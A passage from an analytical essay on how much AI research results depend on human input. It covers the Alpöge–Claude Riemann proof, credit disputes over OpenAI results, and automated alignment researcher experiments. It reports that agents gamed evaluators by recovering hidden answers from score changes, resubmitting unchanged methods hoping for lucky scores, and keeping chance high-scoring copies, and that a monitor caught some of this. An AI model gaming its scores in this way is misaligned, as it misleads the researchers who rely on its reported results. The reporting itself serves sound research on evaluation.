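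Alpöge writes that, at his direction, he and Claude worked on combining "two quite different ideas" from a toy problem, and that he guided them to the right analogous situation. This led them to theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. Each lift in a chain serves as multiplicity. Claude then suggested using a chain of about √*X* lifts, or 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge says that this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians, that there were tens of such moments, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

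How much of the central idea was Claude's depends on how one reads the note. Maier takes it to credit Claude with the whole idea of replacing multiplicity by a chain of lifts. But the passage Mowshowitz quotes says that the toy problem "led us" to examine chains, and credits Claude only with the length.

Alpöge's admission in the note that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument is better evidence. He could hardly have supplied mathematics that he doesn't fully understand, so those parts must have come from Claude, whether it worked them out or knew them from the literature.

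The literature contributed a great deal. Maier reports that the note lists ingredients from across number theory, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) catalogs the published results that the Lean proof uses. Since the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, it must include proofs of any of those results that Mathlib lacks.

The length of the Riemann proof is a poor guide to how much of it is new. The proof is 17 million lines long, but translating the existing human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million. Within five days of the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, rewrote the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines.

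Besides human work, Alpöge and Claude started from an important result by a different AI, an OpenAI result on Stepanov determinants. Alpöge's timeline begins with that result on October 6 and ends on November 16, so the result was only weeks old when they used it.

### Was the human guide necessary?

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that AI could not have found the proof on its own, because it needed extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. Claude's results seem to support him, since it got only a partial result, far from proving the hypothesis, when it was given just encouragement in August, and got a proof when it worked with Alpöge in November.

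But the guidance was not the only thing that changed between the two attempts. OpenAI's October results had appeared, and *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes the model Alpöge used as unreleased, so it may well have been stronger than the one in August. Overall, Alpöge has perhaps had more success than any other individual in getting new theorems out of AI, but in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) cannot tell how much of this is due to skill and how much to having access to better models and more computing power. He suspects some of both.

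Alpöge's own account gives good reason to think that his direction helped, but it doesn't establish that Claude needed it. A fairer test would give the November model the same literature, including the October results, and ask it to prove the hypothesis without telling it where to look. The proof is now public, so this test would work only with a model that hasn't seen it.

The unit distance result is a reason to doubt that a human guide is always necessary, though that problem was probably much easier. A reasonable guess is that guidance matters most near the limit of what a model can do, and that each new model moves this limit. If so, Marcus's claim could be true in November 2026 but no longer hold a year later.

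### When the earlier work goes uncredited

Yang–Mills theories describe the particles that carry forces, such as the gluons that hold atomic nuclei together. Yang and Mills wrote down the first such theory in 1954 (4gravitons, 2026, *Yang-Mills Exists*). Physicists had calculated with the quantum version for decades, but nobody had shown that it is a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. In late October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that it is. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a positive mass, was still open in late November.

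A committee of five physicists and mathematicians examined the proof and accepted it. Its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), describes two kinds of human input that readers could not learn about from the formal proof alone.

One was the definition of success. The theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was really Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests after the AI had finished. The submission passed them. With the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, people had settled the formal definition long before the proof existed.

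The other was the mathematics that the proof built on. Douglas and colleagues write that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". The missing credit is unfair to the people who did that work and makes the AI's contribution look larger than it was. It took specialists who knew the field to notice that steps were borrowed, and a reader who had only OpenAI's submission would have counted those steps as new.

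A similar dispute followed OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 the company announced that an internal model had proved that a three-dimensional solution can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the announcement raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof. Williams' *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that they announced a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof.

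Buckmaster and Alpöge took up an approach by two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown that solutions can break down when a rough external force acts on the fluid. With a great deal of help from several language models, Buckmaster and Alpöge extended the result to smooth forces. Buckmaster credits the earlier pair with the ideas that made the approach possible, and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The human seed here was a research direction and a body of published proofs, which the models helped extend.

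None of this separates AI from human mathematicians, who also extend one another's work. Hardly any theorem would count as original if using earlier work disqualified it. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had predecessors, and Stepanov's argument was a new proof of a result André Weil had established about two decades earlier. Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proofs, described the formal translation of Fermat's Last Theorem as a matter of "thousands of pages of the literature", although most people think of the theorem as Andrew Wiles's.

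What other people had done with the same material is more informative. Mathematicians had access to most of the ingredients of the Riemann proof but had not combined them. In 80 years they had not found a better arrangement of points than Erdős's grids. The literature may have been essential to both results, but it clearly wasn't enough for the people who knew it best to reach them.

Mathematicians usually know which papers they relied on, but a model may reproduce an argument from its training data without being able to identify the source. Its list of references is therefore weaker evidence of what it used. Persiflage expects customs about credit to change and thinks today's disputes over recognition will come to seem peculiar. Even if nobody cares about credit, an accurate list of sources is useful for measuring seed dependence.

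### What the successes leave out

These cases are famous because they succeeded, so we cannot use them to estimate how often AI succeeds. Larger collections have the same problem. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results (706 by Williams's count, 722 by Häggström's), and Quanta Magazine reports that about a third came with formal proofs. That many results could come from 1,000 attempts, a success rate of about 70%, or from 70,000 attempts, a rate of about 1%.

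The release shows that AI's successes extend well beyond a few famous problems. It is weaker evidence that AI can work independently of people. The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians had not asked for this work. But according to Häggström, each manuscript addressed a well-known open problem, so people had still chosen the questions and worked out how to state them.

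Erdős's problems would make a fairer sample. He posed more than a thousand, from famous conjectures to questions that few people have ever tried, and mathematicians keep a numbered public list of them. Monash Lens reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, recently proved number 1196 with a language model. As an amateur, he probably contributed less expert direction than Alpöge did, which further suggests that some problems don't require it, although this is another success chosen because it was news.

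To get a rate from such a list, someone would have to choose the problems in advance and record every attempt, including the failures. The successes would then need sorting by origin:

- In some cases the model finds an answer that somebody had already published, and the problem counted as open only because nobody had noticed. Here the literature supplied the whole solution.
- In others, the model adapts a known argument to a case that nobody had tried.
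- The remaining cases contain an argument that specialists don't recognise.

Only the last group is good evidence of new ideas, and even there a specialist may not know the relevant paper. The boundary between the second and third groups is also a matter of judgement. The Riemann proof derives from Stepanov's but replaces his multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether it is an adaptation or a new argument.

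The Riemann hypothesis does have one advantage over the other cases, because people had named it in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, points this out in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. With earlier results, a sceptic could say that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it. That objection is much weaker when people chose the problem decades before anyone had a suitable machine.

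It is a good answer to the objection that the problem was picked after the fact, but it describes only one success. Alpöge chose the direction, and an earlier run had tried 650 ideas on the problem without finding a proof.

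## The weak-to-strong experiment with nine automated researchers

Some alignment problems have a numerical score, even though no proof can settle them, so an automated researcher can try many methods and keep the best. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on one of these problems. The nine agents mentioned earlier, which were given vague research directions, looked for ways to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to teach it.

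### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, then at OpenAI, introduced this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for a future one. AI companies train their models partly on people's judgements of which answers are good. If models become much more capable than people, many of those judgements will be unreliable, and a model may learn the mistakes too. Nobody can test this directly yet, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the person and a large one in place of the more capable AI.

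The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct answers and measure its accuracy. This is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, mistakes included, and train the large model on those labels. This is the strong student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the teacher's level towards the ceiling:

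PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%. The PGR is then 10/20, or 0.5. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had learned from correct answers scores 1. The formula divides by the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, so a small gap makes the score noisy. One percentage point of student accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 in this example, but would change it by 0.2 if the ceiling were only 5 points above the teacher.

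A student can outperform its teacher because it learned a lot before this training, and imperfect labels may be enough to bring that knowledge out. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks. Adding a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. But none of their methods worked consistently in every setting, and results were particularly poor for predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer.

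They also warn that the stand-in may be too easy. These students learned from text that already contains many human-level judgements, so the right answers are already there to elicit. The training text of a model that exceeds human ability may not contain such clear examples of the judgements it needs.

### From 0.23 to 0.97

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose the preference task, in which the model sees two chatbot replies and picks the better one. Their teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and their student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. Both are small enough that each training run takes less than two hours. Some of the test examples came from the datasets used in training, and the rest came from two other benchmarks.

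Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. These were training the student on all of the teacher's labels, training it only on the labels the teacher was confident about, drawing out the student's own judgement without any labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

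The agents had several advantages in this comparison. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. They tuned existing methods, while the agents could also invent new ones and build on the researchers' finished code. The agents improved greatly on a week of human work, but we can't tell how people would have done with the same time and freedom.

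Some of the 0.97 is probably luck, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set" but do not estimate the resulting bias. The bias is unlikely to explain most of the gain, since the best method also worked on two other kinds of data.

### What the agents started with

The agents designed their own experiments, but they had all five kinds of seed:

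| Kind of seed | What the agents received |
|---|---|
| Starting artefact | Working code for the human baselines, and helper functions for training and running models |
| Research direction | One short, vague direction for each agent |
| Literature | Whatever Claude had learned in training, and the published methods behind the baselines |
| Problem formulation | The choice of teacher, student and task, and datasets with the correct answers removed |
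| Evaluator | A remote server that returned the PGR of any set of predictions |

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization and PGR Metric*, a summary of the released code, also lists saved baseline results and a file of ideas, which may just contain the directions. The agents also shared a forum and a store of code, but these held mostly the agents' own work.

Wen and colleagues removed only one of these seeds, the research directions, in a full-scale comparison. They did not run the agents without the baseline code, for example, so nobody knows how much of the result depends on it.

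### Nine directions or none

In this comparison, each agent in one team of nine had a different direction, and the agents in another team of nine had none. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes one of these directions: "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". Unsupervised elicitation means drawing out what a model already knows without giving it labels.

The team with directions improved faster and finished higher. Anthropic reports that the team without directions reached almost triple the human baseline, or a little under 0.69. That team therefore achieved roughly three-fifths of the directed team's improvement over the human baseline, and the directions were associated with the remaining two-fifths.

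To see why, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering and methods that use the model's internals. They then measured the spread of the agents' ideas at each moment with the Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of agents working in each family. The entropy is zero when all nine agents work in the same family and about 3.2 bits when each works in a different one. Agents without directions soon crowded into a few families, especially self-training, while agents with directions stayed spread out.

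Human directions might help because they contain useful knowledge about which approaches are promising, or only because they make the agents try different approaches, in which case random topics would work as well. Anthropic leans towards the second explanation and suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it had no condition with equally vague directions that were random or machine-written. There was also only one team in each condition, and its nine agents shared their findings, so their results weren't independent and part of the difference could be chance. Chen and colleagues later found that starting agents from researchers' ideas did not improve their results, which seems to conflict with the result of this experiment.

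Besides proposing directions, people chose a problem with a clear score, wrote the baselines and built the datasets. Both teams of agents had all three. Clark calls proposing directions "the only meaningful role a human played in this research", which leaves out most of the table above.

### Why more detailed instructions did worse

Giving the agents specific research ideas worked much worse than giving them vague directions. In development runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the agents to use. Many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice, and the agents spent computing time on them that they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad signs. The pool was also heavily skewed towards a few approaches, such as self-training. Generating more ideas and having models check and debate them reduced the skew but did not remove it.

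This is weak evidence against giving agents specific ideas in general. The ideas were more detailed than the vague directions, but they also differed in being less varied and written by Claude. A varied set of specific ideas from human experts might have done better.

Giving the agents a fixed workflow also hurt their performance. They had to propose ideas, make a plan, write the code, run a quick test, train the model and analyse the results, in that order. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, this led them to start a full training run too early. Without the workflow, they tested the assumption with a small experiment first and continued only if it held.

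Wen and colleagues also see a weakness in evolutionary search, which chooses the next idea by score. If a promising method fails because its training run becomes unstable, the search receives only the bad score and may drop the whole approach. An agent can read the training log, correct a setting and run the method again. The bin-packing agent described earlier worked in a similar way. Wen and colleagues did not repeat any of these development comparisons at full scale.

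### Where the methods came from

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail:

| Method | What it does | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Looks for a direction inside the student that separates better replies from worse ones, then adjusts the student to give consistent answers | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels | 0.78 |
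| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's own representation of the data | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains on the teacher's most confident labels first, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Trusts a label less if the student learned little from that example | 0.62 |

None of these five methods has the record score of 0.97, so the origins of the best method are unclear. The origins of these five are easier to trace.

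The simplest of these methods is the MDL curriculum. One of the human baselines trained only on labels the teacher was confident about. The agents' method does this first, then continues on the full dataset with smaller steps. It is a small extension of code the agents already had, but its PGR was 0.68, and no baseline exceeded 0.23. A person could easily have tried it, so the human baselines seem easy to beat, although some of the difference may come from tuning and repeated submissions.

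The *EM posterior* method corrects the teacher's labels using estimates of the teacher's error rates and the student's own predictions. Suppose the teacher picks reply A. For examples like this one, the method estimates that the teacher picks A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is. The student, before any training, gives A a 30% chance of being better. Bayes' rule combines these into a probability of (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4), or 43%, so the corrected label leans towards B although the teacher chose A. The method trains the student on such labels, uses the improved student to re-estimate the teacher's errors, and repeats the process once more.

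Both main ideas appear in the paper that introduced the problem. Burns and colleagues list noise modelling among the common ways to learn from unreliable labels. They also note that a weak teacher's errors are "instance-dependent", meaning the teacher is more likely to be wrong about some examples than others. The agents' contribution was to turn these ideas into a working method for this task and combine them with the student's own judgement.

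The highest-scoring method of the five also builds on known work, a technique called CCS for discovering what a model knows without labels. Burns and colleagues cite CCS, which comes from Burns's own earlier research. It uses the fact that a statement and its opposite can't both be true. Here, the agents showed the student each pair of replies in both orders. The method finds a direction in the student's internal activity that gives consistent answers, and uses the teacher's labels to decide which end of that direction means "better". It then gives more weight to examples on which the direction and the teacher agree.

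The second half of the method makes small random changes to the student and keeps moving towards those that make its answers more consistent and confident. To test consistency, the method swaps the order of the two replies. If the student gives whichever reply comes first a 90% chance of being better, it is judging by position, and its consistency is only 1 − |0.9 − (1 − 0.9)| = 0.2. If the chance it gives the first reply falls from 90% to 10% after the swap, its consistency is 1. Finally, the method discards the most extreme predictions from 16 separately trained students and averages the rest. Rewarding confidence resembles the extra term Burns and colleagues had used, and averaging many models is a standard way to reduce errors, but the combination may well be new.

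Clark quotes an example direction, combining weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation. It describes the two highest-scoring methods in the table rather well, since both combine the teacher's labels with judgements drawn from the student. It is unknown whether the agents that found these methods had been given that direction. But even a vague direction can contain the central idea of a good solution, which is a reason to doubt that the directions helped only by keeping the agents from pursuing the same ideas.

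### How alien was "overlap density"?

Wen and colleagues describe most of the methods as intuitive and simple but call a few "alien", giving overlap density as their example. The term comes from earlier human work on the same problem, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024), which introduced it to explain why a student can outperform its teacher.

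Shin and colleagues' explanation is that some examples contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher can use, and a hard one, which only the student can learn. The teacher can use the easy pattern to label these overlapping examples correctly. The student can then learn the hard pattern from them and apply it to examples that lack the easy one. Overlap density is the share of examples that contain both patterns. To find the overlapping examples, Shin and colleagues first set aside the examples on which the teacher is least confident, which probably contain only the hard pattern. From the rest, they pick those most similar to the ones they set aside.

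The agents' algorithm scores each example on four things: whether a simple classifier can predict the teacher's label from the student's internal representation, whether similar examples have the same label, how many similar examples there are, and whether the teacher is fairly but not completely sure (about 89%). It then keeps the highest-scoring half. It doesn't look for examples with only the hard pattern or measure similarity to them, so the name fits the method by Shin and colleagues better.

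The agents' method therefore shared a name and a general aim with the earlier paper's: to choose the data that will teach a student most despite a weak teacher. The model could have learned the term in training, since the paper appeared in December 2024 and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the limit of Opus 4.6's training data. The four-part score may be original, but the method is poor evidence that the agents had ideas people would not have considered, because people had published the underlying idea 16 months before the experiment appeared.

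*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduced the word "epiplexity" in January 2026 for the information that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. The model's training data ended before then, so the agents probably got the word from the people who set up the project or from something they looked up themselves. They used it for a much simpler quantity, which is how much the student's error on an example falls between the first and last time it trains on that example.

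People can still understand all five methods, and Wen and colleagues write that checking them took far less time than proposing them would have. The methods also stopped becoming more complicated partway through the runs, while the PGR kept rising. This is some reassurance that the agents were not just adding more tricks, but we would also expect it if the later gains came from adjusting settings or keeping lucky runs, as in many of the program searches described earlier.

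### Moving the methods to new data

The best test of the methods is to try them on a problem other than the one the agents developed them for. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to datasets where the student judges whether a mathematical solution or a piece of code is correct. They allowed themselves to adjust each method's settings but not to add or remove parts.

The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline on code. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method depended heavily on the student's judgements before training, which were much weaker for code than for mathematics.

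The production trial was less successful. The researchers used the EM posterior method to train Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which replies are more helpful. Accuracy on held-out examples rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The research report identifies this method as the one with a PGR of 0.78, well below the record. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless reports the trial as a failure of the agents' best method, and Anthropic's announcement also calls the method their most effective. Nobody seems to have tried the record method at production scale.

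The suggested cause is similar to the one for the failure on code. The EM posterior method uses the student's own untrained preferences to correct the teacher, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, because they asked the model only for a single letter, A or B, and did not let it reason first. If so, a better way of asking might make the method work, but this trial provides no evidence that the agents' work improves a production model.

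Anthropic says that agents tend to exploit the peculiarities of the models and data they work with. This is also a form of seed dependence, because people chose the two small Qwen models and the preference data, and the agents found methods that suited them. Wen and colleagues add that approaches that failed on such small models, including reinforcement learning, might work on larger ones. So a different choice of models could have led the agents to different methods. Wen and colleagues recommend using several datasets during the search and testing the results on entirely new ones.

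### Scoring well without solving the problem

The agents also found ways to raise the score without the student learning from the teacher. On the mathematics data, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the student choose it. On the code data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others recovered some of the hidden answers from how the score changed between submissions, or trained many copies of a model and kept the one that happened to score highest. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

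The researchers had tried to remove exploitable patterns, but they had not predicted any of these tricks. When they fixed the environment, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. At any practical limit, the agents simply planned their submissions more carefully. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports similar behaviour in two later experiments at Arcadia Impact, where some agents resubmitted nearly identical work to try to get a higher score by chance.

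A held-out test does not always catch this. For mathematics and code, Wen and colleagues included harder or different problems in the test set, but methods that exploited patterns in the data still did well because the test problems had the same patterns. They therefore used only the preference data for the main search.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Their experience supports this for problems that have a score. The agents needed little help to find methods, but people had to build the test, repair it repeatedly and throw out entries that had earned high scores unfairly.

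## Sixty safety research runs with and without a human idea

In August 2026 Chen and colleagues reported a larger comparison than the April one. In 30 runs the agents began with an idea from an experienced safety researcher, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

### Ten failures and one score

The task in each run was to train one of ten bad behaviours, or alignment failures, out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five AARs running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They could use any training method that took about half an hour on one GPU, but they could not copy answers from Claude or any larger model. Another copy of Claude read each method's code before it ran and rejected methods that broke the rules.

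Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the headroom closed, which is the method's improvement over the untrained model's score divided by the gap between that score and a perfect score. A method that raises a model's score from 0.60 to 0.80 closes half of the headroom, because (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5.

The AARs tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method has to improve every benchmark to score above zero. With three benchmarks, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the shares. Shares of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 give (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8)^(1/3), or about 0.43. If the second benchmark does not improve, the score is zero, although the ordinary average would still be about 0.43.

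The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Each test has only 200 or 300 questions, so this check can miss a drop of 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following became worse under all ten winning methods, falling by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote in the first version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, that the methods preserved general capability. The latest version says "largely" preserved, and its title drops "reliably" and specifies "well-characterized" failures.

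Three further tests checked whether the improvements were real. On a benchmark held out from the AARs, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The third test used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model generates situations that might provoke the bad behaviour and another scores the worst thing the target does. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. This is the cleanest of the three tests because nobody used Petri to choose the winning methods.

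### One attempt against 150

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method in detail, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times.

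The table gives the headroom closed by the best human idea and the best AAR method, with figures from Chen and colleagues.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Human ideas | Best human idea | Best AAR method | Hours until AARs led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 7 | 10% | 67% | 14.5 |
| Deception | Says what it knows is false when pressured | 6 | 68% | 82% | 9.7 |
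| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 5 | 0% | 96% | 0.0 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 4 | 12% | 26% | 7.4 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 4 | 0% | 60% | 6.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 3 | 15% | 79% | 2.8 |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 1 | 23% | 41% | 3.5 |
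| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | – | – | 57% | – |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | – | – | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | – | – | 39% | – |

The table shows human scores regardless of whether the ideas passed the capability check. The hours refer to the best human idea that passed the check or, for power seeking, to the only idea.

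The AARs overtook the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Five AARs worked at once, so this took about 32 hours of agent time. At the study's rate of $4 an hour for running the model, that is about $130, excluding GPUs. By comparison, eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

The comparison favours the AARs, however, because the human researchers never saw any results. An AAR whose method failed on one benchmark could see the failure and correct it, while a human idea with the same flaw scored zero. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, and the experiment can't show whether each was a bad idea or needed only one small correction.

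The AAR figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. Some AARs tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score, which one AAR described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those were resubmissions of this kind.

In Anthropic's summary of the deception result, AARs closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The first figure averages the winning methods of several runs, and the second averages all six human ideas, including the poor ones. Comparing the best AAR method with the best human idea gives 82% against 68%.

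Even that difference may matter little in practice. Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit deception methods from different parts of the leaderboard, scoring them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method improved by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. A human idea that ranks somewhat below the winner on the leaderboard could therefore do just as well in an audit.

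Chen and colleagues see this as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, AARs find promising methods, and people refine those methods. They do not treat it as a direct contest.

### Thirty runs with a human idea and thirty without

Chen and colleagues then gave each of the same 30 ideas to a new team of AARs as a seed. They also ran 30 matching teams, on the same failures and models, that received no idea. Each failure therefore has as many runs with an idea, and as many without one, as it has ideas in the table, from seven for jailbreaks to one for power seeking.

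The seeded AARs first had to implement the researcher's method faithfully and measure its performance. Then they had to improve it by adjusting its settings, fixing its weaknesses and combining it with other techniques. The prompt described the idea as "the thing to beat, not a cage", and the AARs could drop it if another approach clearly did better after the original had been given a fair trial.

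Teams with a human idea scored about the same as teams without one. Chen and colleagues conclude that current AARs may not need specific guidance from experienced researchers to find good methods.

A large benefit would probably have been visible, but one of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed. The failures differ greatly in difficulty, with the best methods closing anywhere from 26% to 96% of the headroom, so an average across them is noisy. The results for each single failure come from seven or fewer pairs of runs.

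In the main comparison, all five AARs in a team had the same idea. A second experiment, on jailbreaks, tested whether a variety of ideas would help more. It compared seven runs each of teams with no human idea, teams that shared one, and teams whose AARs each had a different one. The three types again performed similarly, and the teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead.

The variety did not last. Claude sorted the methods into eight families, and Chen and colleagues used the same entropy measure as in the April study to track their variety. Teams with five different ideas began at 1.9 bits and teams that shared an idea began at 1.5, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of the latest eleven methods come from one family.

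### What the runs without a human idea still had

The teams without a researcher's idea had plenty of other human help. The survey that every AAR read gave the steps and settings needed to reproduce each published method.

Their instructions named the benchmarks that people had chosen and gave a short hint about how to improve on each one. For one hallucination benchmark, the hint was to answer using only what the passage states. This is hardly a research idea, but it tells the AAR what kind of behaviour to train. Both groups had these hints.

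So the experiment can only test whether an AAR that already has the literature also needs a person to set its direction. The AAR is also free to abandon the human idea, which weakens the test because a seeded run could become an unseeded one after its first few attempts.

The deception runs show that a researcher's idea might add little to the survey. The best human idea and the winning AAR method both ask the model a neutral question, keep its honest answer, and train it to give that answer again when the question comes with pressure or a false claim. Both write-ups cite the same two earlier papers for this kind of training. The researcher concentrated the training on questions where the model had given in. The AAR paired examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting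 everything.

If most of the researchers' ideas extended published work, as this one did, the AARs could have found the useful part anyway. The researchers' ideas were, if anything, slightly more original than the AARs' own. A panel of Claude models rated each idea from 1 to 100 on how unlikely another researcher would be to think of it. The human ideas averaged 42, typical AAR ideas 33, and the winning AAR methods 36. Scores of 21 to 40 mean an obvious combination of standard techniques, and 41 to 60 a less obvious adaptation. An idea that appeared nowhere in the literature might have helped more, but these researchers had eight hours and could not run experiments, so few such ideas were likely.

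### How closely the methods followed the literature

The AARs relied heavily on established approaches. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one earlier paper and trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The AARs did change approach on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, switching from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimisation about halfway through, when preference optimisation began to work better.

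The 98% figure makes the sycophancy methods sound more alike than they were. Chen and colleagues repeated that search with limits on what the AARs could use:

| What the AARs could use on sycophancy | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unmodified public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any data, including data they made | 4.5% |
| As above, plus training the model to match a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
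| Any training method | 26.4% |

The winning method changed the internal activity of a copy of the model to make it less sycophantic, then trained the model to imitate that copy. Its parts are all known techniques, but it closed more than four times as much of the headroom as ordinary fine-tuning did, so the AARs did more than repeat a published method. Each row is one run, and these methods had no held-out test or audit.

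The limits are part of the problem formulation, and changing them had a much clearer effect than adding a human idea. If people had allowed only ordinary fine-tuning, the AARs would have looked far less capable.

A further set of runs removed parts of the AARs' working environment, again on sycophancy. The scores are for the first 150 methods:

| Internet | Literature survey | Shared results | Headroom closed |
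|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |

Of the two runs without internet access (the second and third rows), the one without the survey scored nearly nine points lower. The full setup, which had both the survey and internet access, scored only 2.6 points more than the run with neither. Each row is a single run, and Chen and colleagues say repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than the gaps in the table.

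So the nine points are weak evidence that the survey helps, and even weaker evidence about the literature as a whole, because Claude could still draw on what it had learned in training during the run without the survey or the internet.

### Demanding new ideas

The model may stay close to the literature by default, even if it is able to move beyond it. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a filter to two searches. A Claude model with web access rated how surprising each proposal was, and the AAR could train a model only if the rating was above 60. The AAR could submit any number of proposals.

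| | Surprise rating of winner | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, no filter | 39 | 23% |
| Sycophancy, with filter | 64 | 34% |
| Power seeking, no filter | 42 | 41% |
| Power seeking, with filter | 66 | 41% |

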